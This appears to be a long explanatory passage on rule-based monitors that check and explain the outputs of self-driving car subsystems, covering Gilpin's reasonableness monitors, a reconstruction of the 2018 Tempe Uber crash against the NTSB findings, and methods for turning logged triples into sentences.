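For vehicle plans, Gilpin made 24 test cases by combining four lights (red, yellow, green and none), three motions (forward, turn and stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 correctly. She comments that this makes sense, given the countable number of rules and combinations. The cases use the same few conditions as the rules, so the result confirms that the program applies its rules as intended. It is weak evidence of how the monitor would judge situations the rules don't account for, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light.

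The test on captions was harder. Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions, half of them reasonable and half not, and the monitor classified 82 correctly. It rejected 10 reasonable descriptions and accepted 8 unreasonable ones. She traced 14 of the 18 errors to ConceptNet and the other 4 to the parser.

The monitor erred on 18% of the descriptions. Its errors included rejecting 10 of the reasonable ones, or one in five, which would be a serious problem on the road. If one caption in a thousand were absurd, a monitor with these rates would raise about 200 false alarms for every absurd caption it checked. The real rates could be quite different, since Gilpin made up the descriptions herself and had not tested the monitor on machine-written captions.

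In one of the ConceptNet errors, the monitor judged it reasonable for a hamburger to cross the street because a hamburger "is an animal that can move on its own". The program had followed two ConceptNet links, (hamburger, IsA, food) and (food, IsA, animal). Gilpin observes that the judgement is wrong even though the reasoning is sound.

The explanation leaves out the step through "food", where the bad link is. The code in the thesis's appendix records only the final triple, (hamburger, IsA, animal), with the reason "ConceptNet IsA link". A builder should store every link in the chain so that anyone investigating the error can find the entry to delete.

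Gilpin also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations were about vehicle plans and half about captions, and each half included both reasonable and unreasonable verdicts. The mean rating was 3.94. Raters found the explanations of reasonable verdicts slightly more convincing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

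These ratings measure how an explanation sounds, which depends on its wording and on what the reader already believes, so a false explanation can still score well. In one of Gilpin's sample explanations, the reasoning is that a yellow light means "stop if safe", which is inconsistent with going, so it is unreasonable for the vehicle to go. This sounds plausible but is wrong if the car is too close to the junction to stop safely, because "stop if safe" then doesn't require it to stop. A better study would have included explanations with deliberately wrong reasons to see whether raters scored them lower, but Gilpin doesn't report doing this.

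### Plausible but false captions

The method's main limit is that the monitor receives only the subsystem's output, so it can check whether "a dog crosses the street" is plausible but not whether there is a dog. If the network has mistaken a child for a dog, the caption still passes, because the rules allow animals to MOVE. Gilpin acknowledges that in an actual captioning system, a reasonable caption must accurately describe its photo, which she considers "much harder to enforce" than her rules.

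The opposite error is also possible. The monitor would reject a correct report of a wall crossing a street on the back of a lorry. This is one more reason for the car to keep avoiding the object when it discounts the label. Gilpin also thinks reasonableness should be a score instead of a yes or no.

As with the wall, the monitor also cannot determine why the network chose a label. Catching a plausible falsehood requires a second source, such as a laser sensor with its own monitor, and finding the cause requires experiments on the network. Later sections cover both.

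### Alerts in a factory network

A system for industrial security shows that an explanation can be plausible without giving the actual cause. In *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022) worked with a small automated production line with a conveyor belt, a camera and several networked computers. They stored its activity as triples and trained a neural network on normal operation. The network then flagged unlikely triples, such as an application connecting from an unusual address.

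Gilpin wrote her constraints by hand, but this system learned its patterns using a program called DL-Learner, which compared suspicious events with normal ones and produced 16 descriptions of how they differed. Another program turned these into stiff but readable English, such as "Security Breach is something whose service is SSH" (SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer).

The team triggered a series of suspicious actions, and the network raised 105 alerts, of which 41 were false. The learned descriptions fitted all 64 true alerts but only 14 of the false ones. An analyst who ignored every alert that no description fitted would have skipped 27 false alarms without missing a true alert.

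Himmelhuber and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They used a separate tool to estimate which triples had influenced the network in each case, and kept an alert only if its explanation overlapped with those triples. This left 3 false alerts, but it also removed 25 of the 64 true ones. In those 25 cases the explanation fitted a real attack but, by this measure, did not reflect why the network raised the alert. The tool's estimates may be wrong, and the whole test took place on one demonstration system. The 25 explanations are still useful to an analyst who wants to find attacks, but they would mislead an engineer who wants to know how the detector works.

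The CONVINCE project's *Semantic Reasoning Tutorial* describes a related design for a simulated robot, in which the verdicts of runtime monitors go into a knowledge base with an ontology and rules.

### Language models as the source of common sense

More recent monitors tend to replace ConceptNet with a language model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a monitor that gives the model a description of the scene and asks whether anything in it might cause unsafe behaviour. The model answers "Normal" or "Anomaly" with a confidence score. It is unlikely to mistake a hamburger for an animal, but when it makes other mistakes, an engineer cannot look up the faulty entry and delete it, as they could in ConceptNet.

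*ConstraintChecker* (2024) keeps more of the older structure. Fixed rules select the constraints that a common-sense triple has to satisfy, and a language model checks whether it satisfies each one. A failed constraint can change the verdict from plausible to implausible, but never the reverse. The record can still show which constraint failed, but not the basis for the model's answer.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, add a comparison with what the car does, which the pedestrian rule lacked. Their monitor gives a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, a 2.5-second stretch of driving video that ends before the outcome is visible. The model outputs the action that the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. An explicit rule then compares this action with the car's motion. If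 the scene required a stop and the car carried on, the monitor reports an "anomaly".

On 235 computer-generated clips, this monitor was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged the video in a single step. It caught 85 of the 110 anomalies instead of 59, but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. In the 181 clips where the required action had passed as correct, the comparison went wrong only once, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the model misinterpreting the scene.

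The monitor was also better at catching needless reactions than failures to react. Adejumo and colleagues report both for a variant in which people had marked the moment of decision in each clip. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the lane. The median clip took 46.9 seconds to process, so for now this monitor can review a drive afterwards but can't intervene during one.

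## Settling disagreements between subsystems

When each subsystem in a car has its own monitor, the monitors' verdicts can conflict. For example, the camera may report a wall where the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, has found a large moving object. Gilpin built a system called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE) to resolve such conflicts.

### Committees and a supervisor

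Gilpin took the design from human organisations in which committees report to a supervisor. Her simplified car has a committee for vision, one for the lidar, and one for "tactics", meaning the brakes, steering and power. Each has a monitor with its own rules. One tactics rule is that a car travelling at high speed shouldn't stop suddenly. A monitor treats a report as unreasonable unless some rule supports it, so it also rejects reports that the rules don't cover.

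Each monitor sends its verdict, reasons and recommendation as triples to the explanation synthesizer, which acts as the supervisor. A verdict of "unreasonable" lowers the weight of a subsystem's output without removing it. Gilpin describes a vision system that keeps changing its label for an object as "not corrupted, it's confused". Such a system may still be right that an object is there.

When the reasons conflict, the synthesizer arranges them in a tree and tests them against a list of priorities, in this order:

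1. passenger safety
2. passengers' perceived safety
3. passenger comfort
4. efficiency, such as a better route

An engineer can reorder the list or change what is on it. Gilpin implemented only the first priority, because she wanted to detect failures that cause harm. She sketches the second as cautious driving that also considers "ominous" objects, such as one that looks bigger than it is because of its shadow.

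The ranking is meant to separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. If a car rolls through a stop sign when nobody is around, Gilpin wants the log to record the violation, but she wouldn't call it a failure. She would also let a car ignore a drifting plastic bag, but it should stop for a large object it can't identify.

The synthesizer can settle disagreements only when the subsystems' reports overlap. If the camera describes a traffic light and the lidar describes a parked van, the synthesizer has nothing to reconcile and only produces a summary.

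### What counts as safe

Gilpin defines "threat" and "passenger is safe" in formal logic. In the simplified version below, *s* is a moment, *t* is the next moment, and *x* is any object:

- threat(*x*, *s*) exactly when moving(*x*, *s*) and near(*x*, *s*) and large(*x*, *s*)
- safe(*s*, *t*) if velocity(*s*) = velocity(*t*) and there is no *x* for which threat(*x*, *s*) or threat(*x*, *t*)

A threat is a large moving object near the car. A passenger is safe if the car keeps the same velocity from one moment to the next and there is no threat at either moment.

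The program expands the second definition into a goal tree, with "passenger is safe" at the top and its conditions below. One branch requires the same velocity at both moments. The other requires every object to be harmless at both moments, meaning not moving, not near or not large. If an object fails all three tests, that branch fails, and so does the goal at the top. A reader can see from the tree which object caused the failure, and can ask what would have changed the result. For example, the branch would hold without the triple that describes the object as moving.

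Ordinary traffic situations show how well the definitions work:

| Situation | Same velocity? | Threat? | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving steadily on an empty road | yes | no | yes |
| Braking smoothly for a red light | no | no | no |
| Driving steadily past an oncoming lorry in the other lane | yes | yes | no |
| Driving steadily into a parked lorry | yes | no | yes |
| Braking hard for a cyclist just ahead | no | yes | no |
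| Driving steadily into the same cyclist | yes | yes | no |

The parked lorry is the worst case. Because it isn't moving, the program doesn't count it as a threat and would classify the passenger as safe until the collision. The red light and the oncoming lorry would cause false alarms many times in an ordinary drive.

Gilpin's other wordings are looser than the rule. In one place she asks for "smooth transitions", without a large or sudden change, which would allow gentle braking. The velocity in the formula is also a qualitative description such as "fast", so a small drop in speed might not count as a change. But when a car goes from "fast" to "stopped", the description has to change at some point, and that would break the printed rule. The formula gives sufficient conditions for safety, so failing them doesn't prove that the passenger is in danger, but the goal tree still treats the goal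 as unmet.

The two rows about the cyclist also show that once a threat is near, the goal fails whatever the car does, so it can trigger an alarm but can't help choose between braking and continuing. A builder could fix much of this by defining a threat as anything, moving or not, that the car would hit on its present course. The velocity condition could then allow any change that stays within set limits or responds to a threat.

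A more basic problem is that the priority list has no entry for people outside the car. Its first three entries are about passengers, so the program treats a pedestrian only as a possible threat to those inside. Often this makes no difference, because avoiding a collision protects everyone. But a small child who runs into the road might not count as "large". The program would then report that the passenger was safe, which would probably be true, but it would not account for the danger to the child.

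Gilpin calls the choice of passenger safety straightforward. She adds that weighing outside factors may lead to the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom to save when not everyone can survive. But a car needs a rule about pedestrians even when it faces no such dilemma. An auditor can at least spot the missing rule easily, since the list is only four lines long.

### The Tempe crash in simulation

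On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat. Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the simulated log.

They worked from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents. According to that report, Uber's software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In the simulation, the monitors produced these results, where object 4 is the pedestrian with her bicycle:

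| Monitor | Verdict | Main triples | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | unreasonable | (all_labels, inconsistent, negRel), (all_labels, locatedAt, consistent) | discount |
| Lidar | reasonable | (object 4, hasSize, large), (object 4, IsA, large_object), (object 4, moving, True) | avoid |
| Tactics | reasonable | (input_data, direction, forward), (input_data, speed, fast), (input_data, consistent, True) | proceed |

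The vision monitor found nothing in common between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object except that they could be in the same place. The tactics monitor had recorded the car driving fast and straight for the previous ten seconds, which gave no reason to change speed or direction. So the car had one recommendation to avoid the object and another to proceed.

The synthesizer used the goal tree to settle the conflict. Object 4 was moving, near and large, so it failed all the tests for a harmless object, and the program added a new triple, (object 4, IsA, threat). The triples Gilpin prints don't include nearness, but she describes them as highlights. The new triple violated the passenger-safety goal and gave the synthesizer what Gilpin calls a "strong" reason to trust the lidar over the vision system.

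The resulting explanation begins, "The best option is to veer and slow down." The reasons given are that the car is travelling too fast to stop suddenly and that, although the vision system is inconsistent, the lidar data support a reasonable and strong claim that the car should avoid the object crossing the street.

Gilpin set the most important inputs behind this answer by hand. She made the vision labels alternate between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object to match the preliminary report, rather than taking them from a neural network that had trouble recognising the pedestrian, so ADE found an inconsistency that she had put there.

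She also changed the lidar data. CARLA couldn't simulate a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so she added noise until the detected object was about as long as a bicycle. The threat rule requires a large object, so it might not have fired without the extra length.

The program processed the rest of the raw data automatically. The simulation therefore shows that the synthesizer can combine such reports and reach a sensible conclusion, but not that the car in Tempe would have supplied them.

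### What the investigators found

The NTSB adopted its final report about nine months before Gilpin submitted her thesis, although her account of the crash quotes the preliminary one. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigators reconstruct what Uber's software did from the data it recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor | Predicted path |
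|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar | none |
| 5.2 | unknown | lidar | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | lidar | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown | lidar | alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | lidar | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar | not moving, partly in the car's path |
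| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar | in the car's path |

The changing labels came from the lidar. In the recording from the software's forward camera, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Gilpin's simulation therefore gives the two sensors the wrong roles. If ADE had received the labels in this table, its monitor would have flagged the lidar as inconsistent and recommended discounting it. For most of the time, no useful camera report would have been available to replace it.

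Part of Gilpin's argument still holds after this correction. Whatever label the software chose, there was an object in the road, and the car should have responded to it. To use that fact, a program has to judge a sensor's labels separately from its position measurements. It could then discount (object 4, IsA, bicycle) while keeping (object 4, locatedNear, self), even though both came from the lidar.

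Uber's software already settled disagreements between its sensors by giving some sensors priority over others when tracking an object and by favouring recent observations. But when it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from the typical behaviour of the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The pedestrian was walking across the road, but each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using the earlier positions that would have shown this.

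The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In this case, it never classified the person as one.

The lost history could also have affected ADE if the program that writes the triples had relied on Uber's tracking, because the threat rule requires a moving object. At 5.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software couldn't determine the object's speed, so the triple (object 4, moving, True) could have been missing when ADE needed it. In Gilpin's simulation, a separate program worked directly from the lidar data instead. Anyone who builds a similar system has to decide how the rule should handle a missing speed, since treating "unknown" as "not moving" would repeat Uber's mistake.

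The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, preventing the collision would have taken more braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software was not designed to brake as hard as it could only to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

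The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo and Uber said they did not run both systems partly because the brake module had no way to rank conflicting commands. So a disagreement between subsystems did play a part in Tempe, though not the one in the simulation.

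The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last 6 seconds, she looked back at the road only about 1 second before impact. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed.

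Very little of this could have appeared in ADE's triples:

| Official finding | Could the triples have contained it? |
|---|---|
| The object's label kept changing | Yes, but the simulation attributed the changes to vision |
| The software dropped the tracking history after each change | No, because the monitors checked outputs and not the tracker's internal steps |
| The software had no provision for crossings away from a crosswalk | No, because a missing feature leaves no entry in a log |
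| The software suppressed braking for one second | No, because the tactics triples covered only the car's movement |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Only if someone had logged the car's configuration |
| The operator was looking down | Only with a monitor for the camera that faced her |
| Uber and Arizona provided too little oversight | No, because the evidence was outside the car |

A car travelling fast and straight produces the same tactics triples whether the road is empty or its software is holding back the brakes. A builder could add triples such as (tracker, discarded, history_4) and (planner, suppressed, braking). The builder would need access to the tracker and the planner, and someone would have to realise before the accident that these steps were worth recording.

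The difference matters for repairs, because an engineer who read only ADE's explanation would start with the vision system. After the crash, Uber made two software changes that the explanation doesn't point to: keeping an object's history when its label changes, and braking as hard as the software's limits allow even if that can't prevent a collision.

The claim that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly also depends on when ADE made it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph and was about 74 metres from the point of collision. Under Uber's limits on braking force and on how quickly it could build up, a simple calculation gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, so the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking then, but not if it had started a second before impact. ADE's explanation gives no time, so a reader can't tell which of these situations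 it describes.

### Half the objects scrambled

Gilpin also wanted to test ADE on data from real drives, but people had checked the labels in the published datasets by hand, so there were no serious errors to find. She looked for mistakes made by existing recognition programs instead. Most of the leading ones weren't open source, and she found no trained model for her dataset, so she created errors herself.

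Gilpin used the "mini" version of nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. The mini version has 18,538 labelled objects. In each snapshot, a program picked half the objects at random and, for each one, either changed its label or increased its size by a random amount. The increase was between zero and two standard deviations, so that the new size wasn't obviously absurd.

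Gilpin averaged the results over ten runs and compared three arrangements. In the first there was no synthesizer, and the program reported every error that any subsystem's monitor found. In the second the program always preferred one arbitrarily chosen subsystem. In the third it used the safety priority. The percentages in each arrangement add up to 100, so they are shares of all the objects and convert directly into numbers:

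| Arrangement | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% (15,869) | 7.1% (1,316) | 7.3% (1,353) |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% (16,480) | 7.9% (1,465) | 3.2% (593) |
| Safety priority | 93.5% (17,333) | 4.8% (890) | 1.7% (315) |

With the safety priority, the program missed 1,038 fewer errors than it did without a synthesizer. Always preferring one subsystem also reduced the misses, but it produced about 150 more false alarms. Only the safety priority reduced both misses and false alarms, which is some evidence that ranking the reasons works better than favouring one subsystem.

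About half of the 18,538 objects contained errors, so the 315 misses are about 3.4% of the errors and the 890 false alarms are about 9.6% of the correct objects. A working car would mislabel far less than half of what it detects, so false alarms would outnumber correct warnings, as with the caption monitor. If one object in a hundred had an error, roughly nine out of ten warnings would be wrong.

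Running the checks less often can reduce false alarms. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses the perception model's uncertainty to decide when to apply common-sense rules. This avoids unnecessary checks on many correct labels, but it would also let through any error the model made with confidence.

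The results also depend on which errors Gilpin inserted. She reports that with much larger changes in size, false alarms and misses both approach zero. But a tiny random increase also counts as an error, although no program could be expected to notice it. Real errors can also share a cause, such as darkness or rain affecting every object in view, whereas the inserted errors changed each object independently.

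More importantly, Gilpin inserted errors only in single snapshots. Errors lasting several snapshots would have required careful tracking, which she left out of her thesis. The Tempe failure was this kind of error, developing over more than five seconds as the labels changed and the history disappeared. The nuScenes figures therefore provide no evidence about how often ADE would catch a failure like the one in the simulation.

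The figures also measure only whether ADE noticed an error. In one example, the scrambling program had labelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and ADE correctly objected that the object was too tall for a cone. But its explanation ends, "Ignoring objects detected to the right." The pedestrian was on the right, fairly close to the car. Noticing that mistake would count as a success in the table, yet a car that acted on the explanation would ignore a person. The explanation also contradicts Gilpin's own principle that the car should give an unreasonable report less weight without disregarding it.

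### Work since the thesis

*Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) presents ADE and describes symbolic explanations as a "debugging language" for machines with several subsystems. Gilpin develops this idea in *Accountability Layers* (2023), where she distinguishes the internal explanations that subsystems use to justify their actions from the system explanation, which a program assembles from the internal ones for a person to read.

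She also points out that a machine's wrong explanation can't be corrected, whereas a person can change or retract one. She proposes treating an explanation as layers of information, with room for annotations and estimates of confidence. In the Tempe simulation, for example, an investigator could attach a note that the changing labels came from the lidar, and a program with dependency records could then find every conclusion that relied on the original attribution. However, *Accountability Layers* is a one-page statement of aims and doesn't report a test.

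Much of the later work by Gilpin's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, deals with the shortage of realistic failures. AIEA Lab's *Publications* lists a framework for generating dangerous scenes (Xu, Mi and Gilpin, 2022), a method for partly automating the writing of driving rules (Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas, 2023) and work on generating simulated traffic under constraints (Chauhan and Gilpin, 2025). *Frame-Based Scenes Understanding* (Liu and Gilpin, 2025) uses structured representations of driving scenes. According to her AIEA Lab profile, Gilpin now studies how to use generative models to stress-test explanation methods repeatedly. As of September 2026, no title on Gilpin's own publication list refers to a trial of ADE in a car on the road.

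*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the failure instead of the subsystems' reasons. It uses a formal theory that roughly counts something as a cause if changing it, under suitable conditions, would have prevented the outcome. It presents one algorithm to find the best explanation and another to find one quickly, and evaluates both on a car whose neural network is supposed to avoid collisions. Applied to Tempe, this approach could compare the effects of keeping the tracking history and removing the braking delay, as long as the model of the car included both.

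## Turning triples into sentences

Gilpin's explanation of the simulated Tempe crash is three sentences long, while the monitors' reasons she prints for it total 20 triples. Verbalisation turns triples into sentences by choosing which ones to include, ordering them, putting them into words and joining the results into readable text. A mistake at this stage can mislead readers even when the reasoning is sound, because most of them will see only the sentences.

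### From a set of triples to a paragraph

The steps are easiest to follow in NaturalOWL, an open-source program that Androutsopoulos, Lampouras and Galanis (2014), in *Generating Natural Language Descriptions from OWL Ontologies*, describe in detail. It writes descriptions of things such as wines or museum exhibits from statements in OWL, the W3C's language for ontologies. A person familiar with the ontology, the domain author, supplies the vocabulary and the preferences. The program then works as follows:

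1. It collects the statements about its subject and converts them into message triples, each of which should fit into one simple sentence. A message triple can modify its relation in a way that RDF doesn't allow. For example, (product145, maxCardinality(madeFromGrape), 1) becomes "Product 145 is made from at most one grape."
2. It chooses which message triples to tell. The author gives each kind an interest score, from 0 to 3 in the museum projects, and the scores can differ for adults and children. The program leaves out what earlier texts have already taught the reader and takes the highest-scoring triples up to a set limit.
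3. It orders them by topic. For a building, everything about its location might come first, then its construction, then its present condition.
4. It finds words for each relation in a sentence plan, which is a row of slots to fill. The plan for "madeFrom" has slots for the subject, the verb "make" in the right form, the word "from" and the object.
5. It merges short sentences. "This is a motorbike. It is red. It is expensive." becomes "This is a red, expensive motorbike." In the museums, three or four triples per sentence suited adults, and two suited children.
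6. It replaces the subject with a pronoun, but only if the previous sentence had the same subject.

A car's builder would face the same choices. For a driver, the triple (object 4, moving, True) deserves a high score and (input, isType, sensor) deserves 0. An investigator may need both, so the scores have to depend on the reader. Pronouns also need more caution here than in museum descriptions. In "The car approached a lorry. It was moving fast," NaturalOWL's rule makes "it" refer to the car, but a reader could easily take it to mean the lorry, so repeating the noun is safer in an accident report.

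One of NaturalOWL's developers spent three days writing the vocabulary for an ontology of wines (5 sentence plans, 67 dictionary entries and 41 names). Ten students then rated descriptions of 95 wines and kinds of wine on a scale from 1 to 3. Sentence fluency averaged 2.80 with the hand-made vocabulary and 1.76 when the program built its phrases from the ontology's own labels. Clarity differed much less, at 2.74 and 2.55, so clumsy sentences can still be clear. A simpler program called SWAT scored 2.66 for clarity, which was not significantly different from NaturalOWL's best result. The students never saw the underlying statements, so their ratings don't measure accuracy.

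Without a sentence plan, the ADE triple (all_labels, inconsistent, negRel) would come out as something unhelpful like "All labels inconsistent neg rel". The 20 printed triples use 13 different relations, so a builder could cover them with about 13 plans. For a larger vocabulary, *Extracting Linguistic Resources from the Web for Concept-to-Text Generation* (Lampouras and Androutsopoulos, 2018) describes a method that reduces the writing done by hand. It collects candidate names and sentence plans from web pages and lets a person pick the best. Readers rated the resulting texts almost as highly as those with a hand-made vocabulary.

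NaturalOWL produces the same text whether a list of features defines a wine completely or only describes it. From the description of a St. Emilion, a reader can't tell whether every wine with those features is a St. Emilion. Androutsopoulos and colleagues accept this because the exact version would sound too formal. The difference matters in a car, because ADE's formula for passenger safety gives only sufficient conditions. A reader who isn't told this may conclude that a passenger who doesn't meet them must be in danger.

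In a project called INDIGO, NaturalOWL also generated the text that mobile robots used to guide visitors around an exhibition about the ancient Agora of Athens. The ontology covered 43 monuments. Androutsopoulos and colleagues call these texts indistinguishable from human writing, but add that they helped to develop the ontology and may have made the program's task easier.

The steps those robots used to describe monuments can also produce an account of what a robot did, if its log represents each action as an entity with its own triples. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has stored (trip_7, destination, ward_3), (trip_7, startTime, 10:02) and (trip_7, blockedBy, closed_door). Suitable sentence plans would give "The trip to ward 3 began at 10:02, and a closed door blocked it." With different interest scores, a nurse could read only about the failed trips and an engineer about all of them.

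### Fixed templates at MIT

Gilpin's monitors do much less. Most of their explanations follow a fixed pattern: a fact about the actor, then "So it is reasonable" or "So it is unreasonable", then the reported action. When the context changes the verdict, the explanation starts with "although". One explanation is that "although a tree cannot propel something on its own", a storm can move a stationary object, so it is reasonable for a tree to hit a car in a storm.

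Every word in such a sentence comes from the template, a triple or the description someone attached to a rule. An engineer who finds a wrong word can therefore look up its source. The template also puts the reason before the verdict and needs no training examples.

Templates can still leave out information. In one case in the thesis, two rules fire, one about a pedestrian in the road and the other against stopping suddenly at high speed. The printed sentence is "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable." It omits the warning about sudden stops, which might change what the car should do next. A builder can prevent this by having the program compare the number of rules that fired with the number included in the sentence.

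### Trained generators and language models

Since 2017, researchers have compared verbalisers on WebNLG, a benchmark that pairs small sets of triples (one to seven in the first version) with matching texts. For years, the best systems were neural networks fine-tuned (given extra training) on such pairs. In early tests, GPT-3, which received only an instruction and no such training, scored far below them.

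That gap has nearly closed. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuned networks with newer language models given an instruction and a few similar examples. One measure was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a text's wording overlaps with human reference texts. On one benchmark, the fine-tuned T5-large scored 58.6, Gemma-4-31B 53.7 and GPT-5 mini 51.9. The newer models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which suits a component that must answer quickly but may understate their ability.

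BLEU is a poor measure of safety because a sentence can match the reference in almost every word and still mean the opposite, as with "The object is moving" and "The object is not moving". Priyanka and colleagues therefore also had people label 220 outputs, two for each of 110 sets of triples. A fine-tuned system and a prompted one had accuracy problems in a similar share of their texts, but the fine-tuned system garbled names and left out triples, while the prompted one added details that no triple supported.

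Fine-tuned systems may invent some facts because they learned from texts that add information to their triples. WebNLG's texts stick closely to their triples, but those of many other datasets don't. Priyanka and colleagues cite GraphNarrative, in which each text contains on average 0.62 entities and 0.74 relations that are missing from its triples.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, tried a compromise. Several language-model agents wrote, tested and corrected a program of ordinary rules, which then ran without any language model. The finished programs averaged 168 lines of Python. Six specialists compared the output of the version written with GPT-4.1 with that of a fine-tuned network, BART, and a prompted language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They checked 100 texts from each:

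| System | Major inventions | Minor inventions | Omissions | Awkward language | Time for the WebNLG test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% | 249 s with a graphics processor |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% | 6,360 s with a graphics processor |
| Rules written by agents | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 7 s on an ordinary processor |

A major invention is a fact that the data doesn't support, and a minor one is an error such as a misspelt name. The rules produced none in 100 texts, but their true rate could still be as high as about 3%. They also omitted facts as often as Llama did.

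Lango and Dušek also ran the systems on triples with switched names, so that the statements contradicted the real world. An automatic judge found unsupported additions in 2.7% of Llama's texts for the true triples and 20.9% for the altered ones. For the rules, the share rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. The judge was itself Llama 3.3, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful. Still, this test is closer to the situation of a car in trouble, because a log that needs explaining often contains something that normally doesn't happen, such as a wall crossing the street. A language model trained on a great deal of text about walls may add a detail that makes the report more plausible.

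Rules are also easier to repair. Lango and Dušek highlighted a random word in each of 25 texts and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that had produced it. The engineers found it every time, in 9.6 seconds on average, and deleting the line removed the word. They also corrected every omission that the specialists had found, nearly always within five minutes. But some programs crashed on dates in an unfamiliar format.

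This evidence favours using a language model while developing a car and rules while the car is driving. The model can draft sentence plans for people to check, and the car can then run them quickly and predictably. A language model could still write longer reports after an accident, provided that something checks each claim.

### When a sentence may use "because"

The most dangerous words to add are connectives such as "because", "so" and "despite", because they add links between facts, and a list of triples usually contains only the facts. NaturalOWL largely avoids this problem because it produces descriptions, in which most sentences just add information about the same subject. An explanation has to give reasons, so it can't avoid the problem.

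In the skid log from the second section, the driver's brake reading was 0.90 at 29.970 seconds, and the wheel monitor reported a skid at 30.010. These entries support the sentence "The driver braked hard, and 40 milliseconds later the wheel monitor reported a skid." A fluent writer would instead write "The car skidded because the driver braked hard." That may be true, but the log contains only the two events and their times. The driver was also turning the wheel, and there could have been ice on the road.

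A dependency record can settle which words a sentence may use. For two statements A and B, the program looks up how it arrived at B and applies this table:

| Wording | What it asserts | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| "B because A" or "A, so B" | A is a reason for B | A derivation of B that has A among its premises |
| "B although A" or "B despite A" | A counted against B, but something outweighed it | A rule leading from A to the opposite of B, and whatever overrode it |
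| "A, then B" | A happened first | The times of both |
| "A and B" | Both are true | Both triples |

If the condition for one wording fails, the program falls back on a weaker wording further down the list. Gilpin's sentence about the tree meets the condition for "although". Under the rules, the report was at first unreasonable because a tree can't propel anything, but the storm reversed that verdict. ADE could also have written that the car should avoid the object although it had been driving steadily. The steady driving led the tactics monitor to recommend proceeding, but the passenger-safety goal overrode this.

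The record must come from the component whose decision the sentence explains, so a monitor's record can't justify "The car braked because a pedestrian was near." Even where "so" is permitted, the facts it connects may be false. The "so" in the monitor's sentence about the hamburger correctly reports the monitor's reasoning, but that reasoning rested on the false premise that food is an animal.

Readers also infer causal links that the text doesn't state. In ADE's explanation of the crash, a recommendation that the car veer and slow down comes just before the statement that it is travelling too fast to stop suddenly. Almost everyone will read the second as the reason for the first, although no "because" connects them. A program that searches only for causal words would miss this link, so it should also treat a recommendation followed by a fact as a claim about reasons. "Too fast to stop" is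 itself an inference, since the triple (input_data, speed, fast) doesn't include a stopping distance.

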